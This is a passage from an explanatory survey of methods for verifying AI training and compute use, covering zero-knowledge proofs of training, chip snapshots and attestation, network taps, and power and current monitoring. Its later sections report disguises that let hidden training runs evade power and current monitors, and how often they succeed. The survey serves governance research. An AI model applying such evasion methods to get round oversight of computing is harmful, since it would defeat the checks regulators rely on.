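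### What training adds to the proof

A proof of inference covers only the forward pass, but each training step also has a backward pass. When the forward pass multiplies a layer's inputs X by its weights W, the backward pass does two more matrix multiplications, which roughly triples the matrix work. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to XW, then XᵀG is the gradient for the weights, and GWᵀ is the gradient passed to the previous layer. Provers can handle the added work with the same sumchecks and lookup tables they use for inference.

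The proof must then cover the optimizer update. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight w, where g is the gradient:

```
m' = β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g
v' = β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²
w' = w − η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − η × λ × w
```

Here η sets the size of the adjustment, λ pulls weights towards zero, β₁, β₂ and ε are constants, and m̂ and v̂ are the new averages, corrected for having started at zero. The arithmetic is simple, but it produces three new numbers for every trained weight at every step, and the prover has to commit to all of them, whereas inference needs only one commitment to the weights.

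The proof must also link the steps from the declared starting weights to the released model, as OVIG does with its intervals. For example, it must show that step 501 starts from the state committed to after step 500. Otherwise, a prover could combine genuine steps from unrelated runs.

Finally, the proof shows that each batch came from the dataset the prover committed to. The prover builds a Merkle tree over the training examples before training starts, and each step comes with a proof that its examples are in the tree. A public seed can fix the order of the examples, as in proof-of-training-data.

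Rounding causes more trouble in proofs of training than in proofs of inference, because an integer copy trained alongside the real model would end up with different weights. The prover has to train in the arithmetic that the proof covers, allow a tolerance at every step, or prove the chip's own floating-point operations.

### From logistic regression to an image classifier

Garg and colleagues built their proof for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. For rounding and similar operations, the prover simulates several computers that do the calculation together, each holding only a random-looking share of the data, and commits to what each one saw. The verifier picks some of them at random and checks their work. This takes the prover little computation, but the proof would grow as long as the computation if the whole training run were proved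 this way, so Garg and colleagues use zkSNARKs, which are short proofs, for the additions and multiplications.

Garg and colleagues tested their proof method on a 4 GB dataset with 262,144 records and 1,024 features. Training took about one second. Proving took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for data checks that the prover could reuse for other models trained on the same records. Together, these steps took about 4,200 times as long as training. Part of the gap comes from the proof's use of large numbers, since training with the same arithmetic took 11.5 seconds even without a proof. The verifier needed about 27 seconds, and the whole proof was under 350 MB. These times leave out a preparatory phase that they did not measure.

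Proofs for neural networks followed quickly. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reported proofs in under a second per step for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. Its system combines the proofs for different layers and steps without following the order of training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented a system called Kaizen and tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier of about the same size. VGG-11 applies each weight at many positions in an image, so one step involves far more arithmetic than the parameter count suggests. The first version of the paper reported a proving time of 22 minutes per step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, from the later conference version.

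At 882 seconds a step, the same prover would take about 102 days to prove 10,000 steps. Including the 218 seconds per step that Liang and colleagues list separately for commitments would bring that to 127 days. A run of 10,000 steps is short. With Kaizen's batches of 16 images, it makes only about three passes through a dataset of 50,000.

Kaizen's final proof is nevertheless small, at 1.63 MB, and takes 130 milliseconds to check however long the run was. It achieves this with recursive proofs. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can prove that it has checked one:

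```
proof 1:  W1 follows from W0
proof 2:  W2 follows from W1, and proof 1 is valid
proof 3:  W3 follows from W2, and proof 2 is valid
```

The verifier needs only the last proof, because checking it also checks all the earlier ones. Ten thousand separate proofs of 1.63 MB each would take up about 16 GB.

Recursion reduces the verifier's work but increases the prover's. The prover can finish sooner by combining proofs in pairs instead of in a chain, because many machines can then prove different steps at the same time. This requires the prover to have saved the state at the start of each step. For 10,000 steps, 14 rounds of pairing are enough. Pairing does not reduce the total amount of computation.

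### Fine-tuning only a few weights

Most recent work on proving language model training covers LoRA fine-tuning. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, LoRA at rank 8 adds two thin matrices with 65,536 weights in total, 256 times fewer. Only these added weights need optimizer updates and new commitments. The original weights stay frozen, so one commitment to them lasts for the whole run.

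*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, October 2025) reports that proving each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for ranks 8 and 16, with texts of 2,048 tokens. The system recursively combines the step proofs into a single proof of 4 to 6 MB, which takes under 200 milliseconds to check. The larger dataset has 200,000 examples, so one pass in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps. At 16.8 seconds per step, the step proofs would take about 15 hours.

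These figures assume that the verifier accepts the frozen model as given. They also depend on training with fixed-point numbers and an approximation of softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Any result within a declared tolerance passes the proof's checks. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that loose tolerances weaken the guarantee and tight ones make proving take more computation. The approximations also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2 to 3 percent.

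They don't report the size of the model either, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* points out, so nobody can tell what the speed would be for another model. That paper also reports new measurements of VeriLoRA, a system that proves single LoRA steps. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens, one step took 253 seconds to prove on an A100 GPU, about 11,100 times as long as the step itself. At 13 billion parameters it took 327 seconds. Proving 3,125 steps of fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter model would take about nine days on one GPU.

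The measurements also show why frozen weights help. Opening the commitment to these weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048. The time to open the intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds over the same range.

Akgül and colleagues' method can also enforce rules about the mix of data. Each example's entry in the Merkle tree includes labels for its source, licence and category. The prover can show, for example, that medical texts stayed below a declared quota in each pass, without revealing which texts it used. A trainer who wants more secrecy can hide which examples went into each batch and prove only that they came from the tree, but then nobody can rebuild the batches to check them independently.

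*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training keep the data private but generally expose the training method, because the verifier has to know which computation the proof covers. A developer whose advantage lies in its training method might therefore refuse to provide such a proof.

### Testing the finished model instead

If proving every training step takes too much computation, a prover can instead prove something about the finished model. For simple models, this can come close to a proof of training. Logistic regression has a single best solution for a given dataset, and *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove that the finished model is near that solution, however it was trained. Neural networks have no such single optimum, so the approach doesn't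 carry over to language models.

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues released in October 2026, proves how a finished language model performs on a test.

1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as the average error in predicting the next token, and which values it will accept.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor picks the test sequences and sends them to the trainer.
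4. The trainer runs the committed model on them and proves the resulting value.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the value is in the accepted range.

The trainer makes the commitment before seeing the test sequences, so it can't adjust the model to them. This protects the auditor only if the sequences are new to the model, since text that was already on the internet could have been in the training data.

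Liang and colleagues estimated that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on an A100 for a test of 512 tokens with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, four of which they considered, and 131 seconds with a model of 13 billion. Checking takes under half a second. They measured the main operators of a language model separately on synthetic inputs and added up the results according to each model's dimensions, so nobody has yet timed a complete proof for a real model. Committing to the weights takes a further 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, but is done only once per model.

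Those commitment times may explain why Liang and colleagues left out training. For the 3-billion-parameter run described at the start, one commitment would take at least six minutes. Making a new one after each of the run's 254,313 steps would take a GPU about three years, more than four times the computing used for the training itself. That total doesn't include proving any of the multiplications.

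Despite its name, zkLLMPoT does not show how a model was trained, because the proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer. Its authors acknowledge this. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifiable testing, which certifies a model's score, from verifiable training, which certifies that a declared procedure produced the weights. zkLLMPoT is verifiable testing. For example, Liang and colleagues cite a case in which further training on biomedical text cut a model's average error on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A proof that the committed model scores 0.99 would support a developer's claim that it has learned the subject, but a model trained on pirated textbooks or copied from a competitor could get the same score and an equally valid proof.

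A 512-token test is also too short to detect small differences in average error reliably. If the error on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2, the average over 512 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.09, so a difference of 0.33 is easy to detect but one of 0.1 is not. Nine such tests would cut the standard error to about 0.03, and proving them would take six to nine minutes for a model with about a billion parameters.

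Such a test is still useful to a customer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* warns that a valid proof of inference doesn't show that a model with many parameters is as capable as its size suggests, so the customer also needs evidence of performance.

### The proposal to prove samples of a frontier run

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose the most ambitious plan so far, which is to verify the pre-training of models with hundreds of billions of parameters by proving small random pieces of it.

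Before the run, the trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model and training procedure. A first proof then shows that the cluster can carry out one step as described, on examples the auditor picks. During the run, the GPUs hash six sets of values per layer at every step, and each step's hashes are chained to the earlier ones. Devices on the network cables also hash the traffic between machines, which gives the auditor a record that the trainer did not produce. Without that record, a trainer could commit to a computation that never happened.

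The auditor then picks a step, a set of values within it and some random entries. The trainer re-runs that step and proves that the entries follow from their committed inputs, including the rounding. The auditor never receives the data, weights or model design, which an inspector who re-runs segments usually needs. The trainer can also commit in advance to a limit on total operations, such as 10²⁵. Each proof would then include a running count, and no valid proof could show a count above the limit.

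The plan proves the floating-point operations that the chips did, so it can't use the sumcheck shortcut, which relies on exact arithmetic. The proof instead has to recompute every sampled entry of a matrix product, which takes about 90 small equations per multiplication and addition. If 1 percent of a product's entries are wrong, an auditor who samples 4,605 at random would miss the error less than once in 10²⁰ attempts, by the usual formula for spot checks. With only one wrong entry in 10,000, the same sample would catch an error about 37 percent of the time.

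Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the trainer's overhead at 2 to 10 percent, roughly five orders of magnitude below an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues for proofs of training. Nearly all of the difference comes from proving less. In their example model, Llama 3.1 405B, one matrix product has about 33.6 million entries, so checking 4,605 of them cuts the work by a factor of about 7,300. Purpose-built equations for floating-point arithmetic cut it by a further factor of about 11. The result is a spot check that doesn't reveal secret information but can miss errors in the entries it doesn't check.

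The 2 to 10 percent also leaves out the proofs themselves. The authors estimate that proving samples from every layer of one step takes 2.6 × 10¹³ equations, or about 7,200 GPU-hours at the speed they assume. Doing this for 300 random steps would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours, which is 22 percent of the 10 million they assume for the whole run. Proving a single matrix product and its backward pass takes only about 8 GPU-hours, so most checks would have to be this narrow. The authors expect a mix of checks to use a fraction of a percent of the training budget.

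Most of the system does not exist yet.

| Part | Where it stood in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Repeatable training | Slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 1.6 to 3.3 percent for one routine, plus 0.2 percent for reading memory; 0.5 to 1.5 percent expected after optimisation |
| Proofs of floating-point operations | Designed, with estimated costs |
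| Proof of a backward pass | Not yet shown for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic |
| Network devices | No open design that can hash traffic at full speed, and no agreed way to match traffic to the model's values |
| Mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres | Outside the first version |

The paper lists 13 open problems and estimates that a working prototype will take about 36 months. It calls the backward pass the riskiest problem, since a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. The title's claim that verification "is possible" is therefore a forecast based on estimates for parts that nobody has combined.

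The exclusions matter too, because many of the largest models are mixtures of experts and developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning. Some common ways of dividing a model among GPUs lose 64 to 89 percent of their communication speed when made repeatable, and the cost estimate assumes someone fixes this. Chips also make occasional silent errors, an estimated 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size, so an auditor couldn't treat one mismatch as proof of cheating.

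### What a complete proof would settle

If someone built a sound proof covering every step from random starting weights to the released model, it would show that each batch came from the committed dataset in the declared order, so no outside document was used at any step. It would also establish the settings and the number of steps, so the verifier would know that the model received no further training in that run.

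A proof of fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning, and the starting model might already have learned the forbidden text. The verifier would also need a proof for that model and for any model it was built on.

A proof can't establish where the data came from. A hash identifies a file's exact content, but not who wrote it or whether the developer had permission to use it. In the system of Akgül and colleagues, the trainer writes the labels for source and licence, so a proof that the data meets a quota is only as reliable as those labels. A publisher could ask the developer to prove that the hash of a particular book is not in the dataset, but a copy with one comma changed would have a different hash and go undetected. Nor would a proof show that another model generated some of the text, or count the computing used to generate it, which matters if a rule limits computing.

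A cryptographic proof of training also would not reveal runs that the developer left out. To check for those, a verifier has to look at the machines.

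## Checking that a data centre ran only the work it declared

A limit on computing power applies to every run, whether or not the developer declares it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the example of a US executive order that for a time required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A regulator that checks only the reports it receives can't tell whether a company failed to report a run.

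The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies have much of it. In principle, a data centre's operator could declare every job, and a verifier could re-run random samples to confirm that the declared jobs are real. An independent measurement would show how much work the machines did in total, and any large gap between that total and the declared work would need an explanation.

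Undeclared work is hard to detect because chips rarely run at full speed. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 30 days they could do at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the declared jobs add up to 10²⁵, the other 60 percent or so might be time the chips spent waiting for data and for each other, or it might be a second training run larger than the declared ones. Estimating the best speed a given job could reach on given hardware is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Measurements inside known data centres also cannot reveal a data centre the verifier doesn't know about.

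### Shavit's design

Shavit proposed in 2023 to have the chips themselves keep the independent record. The system works as follows:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory to the operator's storage. It also hashes the copy and stores the hash where only the firmware can write.
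2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run. For each logged hash, it has to produce a hashed transcript of the run that led to those weights.
3. The verifier checks, by re-running parts of the training, that the transcript really leads to the snapshot. It can then tell how large the run was and whether the run broke a rule.
4. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, or have them shipped to a neutral site. They check the serial numbers, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering.
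5. The countries that make the chips keep track of who owns them, so that an owner can't understate its stock.

A snapshot of a model's weights is useful because the weights depend on everything that happened earlier in the run. Shavit thinks it would be very hard to find a false transcript that leads to exactly the same weights.

Inspectors don't have to visit every chip, because a large run uses many chips and one incriminating snapshot is enough. Let H be the size of the run in operations, a the number of operations a chip can do in a day, and C the number of chips the owner has. To finish within T days, the run needs at least H/(aT) chips. If a chip saves f snapshots a day on average, the chance that it saves at least one in T days is 1 − e^(−fT). To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need to sample this many chips every T days:

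s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fT)))

For example, a run of about 10²⁵ operations on Nvidia H100 chips, which do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, needs about 3,800 chips to finish in 30 days. That is 3.8 percent of an owner's stock of 100,000. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of the chips used will hold at least one from the run. Inspectors then need to sample about 63 chips a month for a 90 percent chance of catching the run. The table gives Shavit's figures for a whole year.

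| Size of the run (operations) | Owner with 1,000 chips | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (PaLM, a 2022 Google model) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

For a given size of run, inspectors always sample about the same share of the stock, 0.8 percent a year for a run of 10²⁵ operations. Faster chips raise that share, because a run then occupies fewer of them. Shavit also considered a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching any run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end would then require about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation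 Treaty, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the legal limit. Snapshots from the part of a run below the limit look the same as those from a legal run, so the run must continue far enough past the limit for inspectors to find a snapshot that shows the violation. The design also assumes that the most capable models will continue to need large runs on specialised chips. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, and many of these lack the security features the design requires, so it can detect only runs above a certain size.

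People also use these chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to recognise a training job. Some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the owner agreed to have monitored.

### What attestation proves

Shavit's inspectors need to know that a chip really ran the logging firmware. Attestation, which is a signed statement by a chip about the software it is running, provides some evidence of this. It typically works in four steps:

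1. The chipmaker puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, a small fixed circuit hashes the firmware before it runs.
3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the hash, so an old statement can't pass as a new one.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate, and compares the hash with that of the approved firmware.

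If everything matches, the verifier knows that a chip with a genuine key reported running the approved firmware. The verifier can then trust the chip's logs if that firmware records snapshots correctly. Attestation does not cover chips that never report. Chipmakers already use related features, and Shavit mentions that Nvidia used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation, so Shavit adds inspections that look for physical damage. He thinks attestation alone might deter most companies. Rival governments may also not trust the chipmaker and its suppliers, on whom the signature depends. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign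 governments, let alone their own. He cites research in which changes made to a chip during manufacture were almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. He also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

### Six layers

Each method has weaknesses, so Baker and colleagues propose combining six that fail for largely different reasons. Their 2025 report covers rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months and draws on 18 interviews with experts.

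| Layer | What it can catch | Readiness | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Almost any undeclared use of a chip that has them | Some versions are common; secure ones need new designs, and older chips might need replacing | Trust in the chipmaker and its suppliers |
| Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips | Mismatches between that data and the declared work | Needs development; the strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips | Devices that both sides have examined |
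| Analogue sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running | False declarations, and work beyond what the operator declared | Unsolved technical problems, but can be added to existing chips | Sealed sensors and a small computer cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know about | Could start soon | How many people are involved and how loyal they are |
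| Interviews with staff | Anything that staff know about | Could start soon | Whether staff can lie without being noticed |
| National intelligence | Anything, including hidden data centres | Already exists | Other countries believing the agency's findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance alone once fully developed. In 2025 they judged that an operator could probably get around the first three until research advanced substantially. Combining layers helps most when they fail independently. Three layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5 percent if their failures were unrelated, but less if, for example, all three relied on the same guards. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can do harm by exposing secrets or concentrating power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

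Inspectors can also visit data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as usable now and as having the strongest precedent in existing treaties. However, inspection takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The same paper cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring, but the scale's creators say this level isn't yet feasible.

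Another survey, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), compares two ways to use signals such as power draw. According to Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the verifier can train a classifier on its own chips with examples of permitted and prohibited work, or it can record permitted work on the operator's chips and flag anything that looks different. The first approach works only if the classifier also works on the operator's chips. The second requires the verifier to know that the operator did only permitted work during the recording. Researchers tested versions of both in 2026.

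### Tapping the network and re-running on site

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that taps the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world, hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data and show that declared work explains it. By the formula for spot checks, if 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 picks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them, however much traffic there is.

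The device has to satisfy two parties who don't trust each other. To let the operator check that the device isn't leaking secrets, a passive splitter in the optical fibre sends the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator then recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else went out. To stop the operator from hiding extra information in harmless-looking traffic, the device rewrites the parts of each network packet that a sender can choose freely, using random numbers that both sides help generate. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because the parts that both rely on are simple pieces of glass that either can inspect.

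Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chatbot service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token it streams to a customer. The operator of a service that streams a trillion tokens a day would therefore have to store about 200 terabytes for each day of traffic.

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they haven't yet reported any detection rates. A tap at the edge of the building is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through the cables, so guards still have to make sure the results can't leave another way. The tap doesn't observe the computation itself, and the method doesn't apply to data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

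Checking the chosen records means re-running the work, but the operator won't want to send confidential data out of the building. Shavit proposed re-running it on a cluster that both sides trust. Cankaya thinks rival states could never share a trusted processor, and instead proposes putting two sets of computers, one for each side, in an isolated room inside the operator's data centre.

1. The verifier sends in the hashes it has picked through a link that carries data in only one direction.
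2. The operator supplies the matching data, along with the settings needed to repeat the work.
3. Each side's computers separately check the data against the hashes, re-run the computation, and test whether it followed the rules, for example by using only approved models.
4. The two sets of computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result goes to both sides.

If the operator can't produce the data, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different output, either the declaration was false or something broke. If the two sets of computers get different results, no result leaves the isolated room. Both kinds of mismatch lead to an investigation. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. He would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs once these become practical for such large workloads,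 which systems like FlashProve might eventually make possible.

Interpreting a mismatch is harder than finding one. A result can change because a cosmic ray flipped a bit or because the software has a bug. If inspectors excuse every mismatch as a fault, a cheat can blame a fault too, but the agreement would soon collapse if they treated every fault as cheating. Cankaya therefore wants extensive trials to learn which faults are common, and an agreed series of steps for investigating them. He leaves those steps to negotiators in his paper, which is a working draft.

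### Measuring power

A power meter on the building's supply doesn't depend on the operator's chips or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested how well readings from such a meter can bound the amount of undeclared work. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same reading is consistent with different amounts of work.

They define β as the largest amount of undeclared computation that a power reading can't rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in its declared number format. If the declared work takes up a fraction h of the machine's capacity, and its energy per operation might lie anywhere between r_low and r_high, then the energy reading leaves room for about

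β = h × (r_high − r_low) / r

where r is the least energy that an undeclared operation could take. A second term, left out here, covers uncertainty about cooling and idle power, and β also can't exceed what fits in the machine's spare time. For example, if the declared work fills half the machine and takes between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, and r is 1.0, then β is 0.2.

On Nvidia A100 chips, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so the meter alone couldn't rule out undeclared work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could normally do in the period. The figure can exceed 1 because some number formats run faster than the declared one. This is an upper limit, but in a test designed to defeat the meter, undeclared work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's capacity went undetected. The limit falls to 5.9 percent if the verifier has more information, such as a re-run of the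 declared work under conditions it has observed. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, that would leave room for 1.5 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations a month. At that rate, an operator could reach 10²⁶ in about six and a half months.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), by the same researchers, examines whether a meter can be used to detect training at all. Its method relies on the chips in a large training run working in step. About once a second, the chips switch between computing, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less, so the building's power draw rises and falls regularly. A service that answers customers doesn't produce this pattern, because requests start and finish at different times.

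The beat isn't perfectly steady, because one overheating chip can slow the whole run. The researchers therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave detection. They cut five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measured how strongly each frequency stood out in each piece. A program then chose one frequency per piece to get the highest total score, which rewarded strong frequencies and small changes in frequency from one piece to the next. It reported training if the score exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set so that only 1 percent of simulated recordings without a large training run would exceed it.

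The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that operators did not try to hide. A simpler test that looked for a single fixed frequency detected 98 percent when the frequency was perfectly steady, but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

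The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising a run, at various strengths. The method still detected at least 95 percent of runs in 43 of the 46 settings. Two forms of one disguise were the hardest to detect, and the stronger form escaped detection in 73 percent of five-minute recordings. With the stronger form, a small language model needed 93 percent more training to reach the same quality.

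A training run lasts far longer than five minutes, so the verifier can combine many recordings. A 1 percent false-alarm rate produces about three false alarms a day from 288 five-minute recordings, so a single flagged recording proves little. The researchers tried counting the flagged recordings over a period fixed in advance, which rarely accused an honest operator but caught fewer runs than their main test. The main test works for any length of observation. For each recording, it takes the chance p that a recording without training would score at least as high, and turns it into a factor

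e = 1 / (2√p).

The verifier turns each recording's p-value into a factor, which is 0.7 for an unremarkable recording with p = 0.5 and 5 for a suspicious one with p = 0.01. It multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five suspicious recordings like that in a row would be enough, since 5⁵ is 3,125. If the recordings are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. It raised an alarm for 44 percent of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day, but would never have caught most of the rest.

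This study used only simulated power readings, because operators keep measurements of whole data centres secret. The training half of the simulation follows published figures, but the researchers built the half that represents serving customers and couldn't check it against real recordings. Other regular work, such as a large batch of automatic tests, can also set off the alarm. The researchers expect that equipment between the chips and the meter could weaken the signal, so a verifier would need to help decide where the meter goes.

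### Measuring the current of a single chip

A probe next to the chip gives a much more detailed signal than a meter on the building. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy on models it was not trained on. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update at the end of each step, when the chip mostly waits for its memory.

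Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. To test the classifier on each disguise, they trained it on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An extra rule aimed at the optimizer update raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary full training. All the results come from one chip, and an inspector would need access to the hardware and probably a constant presence on site.

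The chip's own sensors work nearly as well. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) classified workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy, using readings that several generations of Nvidia chips already report without slowing down. But the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a verifier who uses them has to trust the operator or the chip's security features.

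Kimpson tested the other approach from Scher and Thiergart's survey, detecting training without using any examples of it. He recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU while it generated replies, read prompts or sat idle. He fitted a model to these recordings and set it to flag any five-second stretch that looked different from them. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of stretches with undeclared training under each of the five disguises he tried. In a day-long test with 188 usable episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, it detected every episode, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

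That false-alarm rate is low for one chip but not for a data centre. If 10,000 chips each produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. The true rate during inference is also uncertain, because only about half an hour of the test was inference. Kimpson saw no false alarms in that time, but the data are consistent with up to six an hour.

The result depends on the recording of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice the mistake. Another kind of error made the monitor miss all 188 episodes without raising any alarms. When the recording came from a single session, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson therefore advises inspectors to watch the recording being made, spread it over several days,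 and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings. The version trained on disguised runs found all three hidden runs, but it also labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The version without that training seldom made this mistake, but it missed one hidden run completely. A verifier who trains a classifier elsewhere can't know in advance which result to expect. An alarm from Kimpson's own method shows only that the chip did something undeclared, and it goes off for climate modelling as readily as for training. His test used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises weren't tuned to defeat his monitor.

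### Pacing and compute accounting

In 2026 these methods became part of a debate about pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A company is unlikely to slow down voluntarily if it can't see whether its competitors are doing the same.

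Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed in November that companies keep their computers but use fewer of them to build stronger models. In their example, research that makes models more capable falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing, and serving customers rises to 51 percent. The check on this is a form of accounting:

1. The company logs every job, with its GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or customer responsible. It also records the code and data for research jobs, and the model for inference.
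2. It converts hours on different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, using AI and human reviewers. It also estimates how much time chips spent idle.
3. It publishes the totals, for example every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't make models more capable.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

An auditor who counts chip-hours doesn't need to know how fast the chips ran, because every chip has 24 hours in a day. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours to account for in two weeks. If its log, including idle time, adds up to only 31 million, the auditor knows that 2.6 million are missing. This works only if the auditor knows how many chips the company has, including any it rents elsewhere.

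Sorting the jobs is less certain. Dean and Larsen say they can't precisely define research that makes models more capable, and a safety experiment may also produce a better model. They also worry about executives who lie and conspiracies that management doesn't know about. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies try hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company that reports using 20 percent to develop stronger models might really be using 26 percent. The figure is a theoretical estimate for a system nobody has tried. It is unrelated to Kimpson, Baker and Graham's 5.9 percent, which comes from energy measurements.

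The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also relies on limits on how companies divide up their computing. It recommends starting within the United States and moving to an international system as early as possible. A government can back up companies' accounts of their computing at home with audits, court orders and penalties for false statements, but none of these would work against a rival government that colludes with its own companies. In that case, Cankaya expects that totals, such as the share of computing a company uses for training, would not be enough to stop secret development. He wants evidence that identifies every job, so his design needs taps, guards and isolated rooms.

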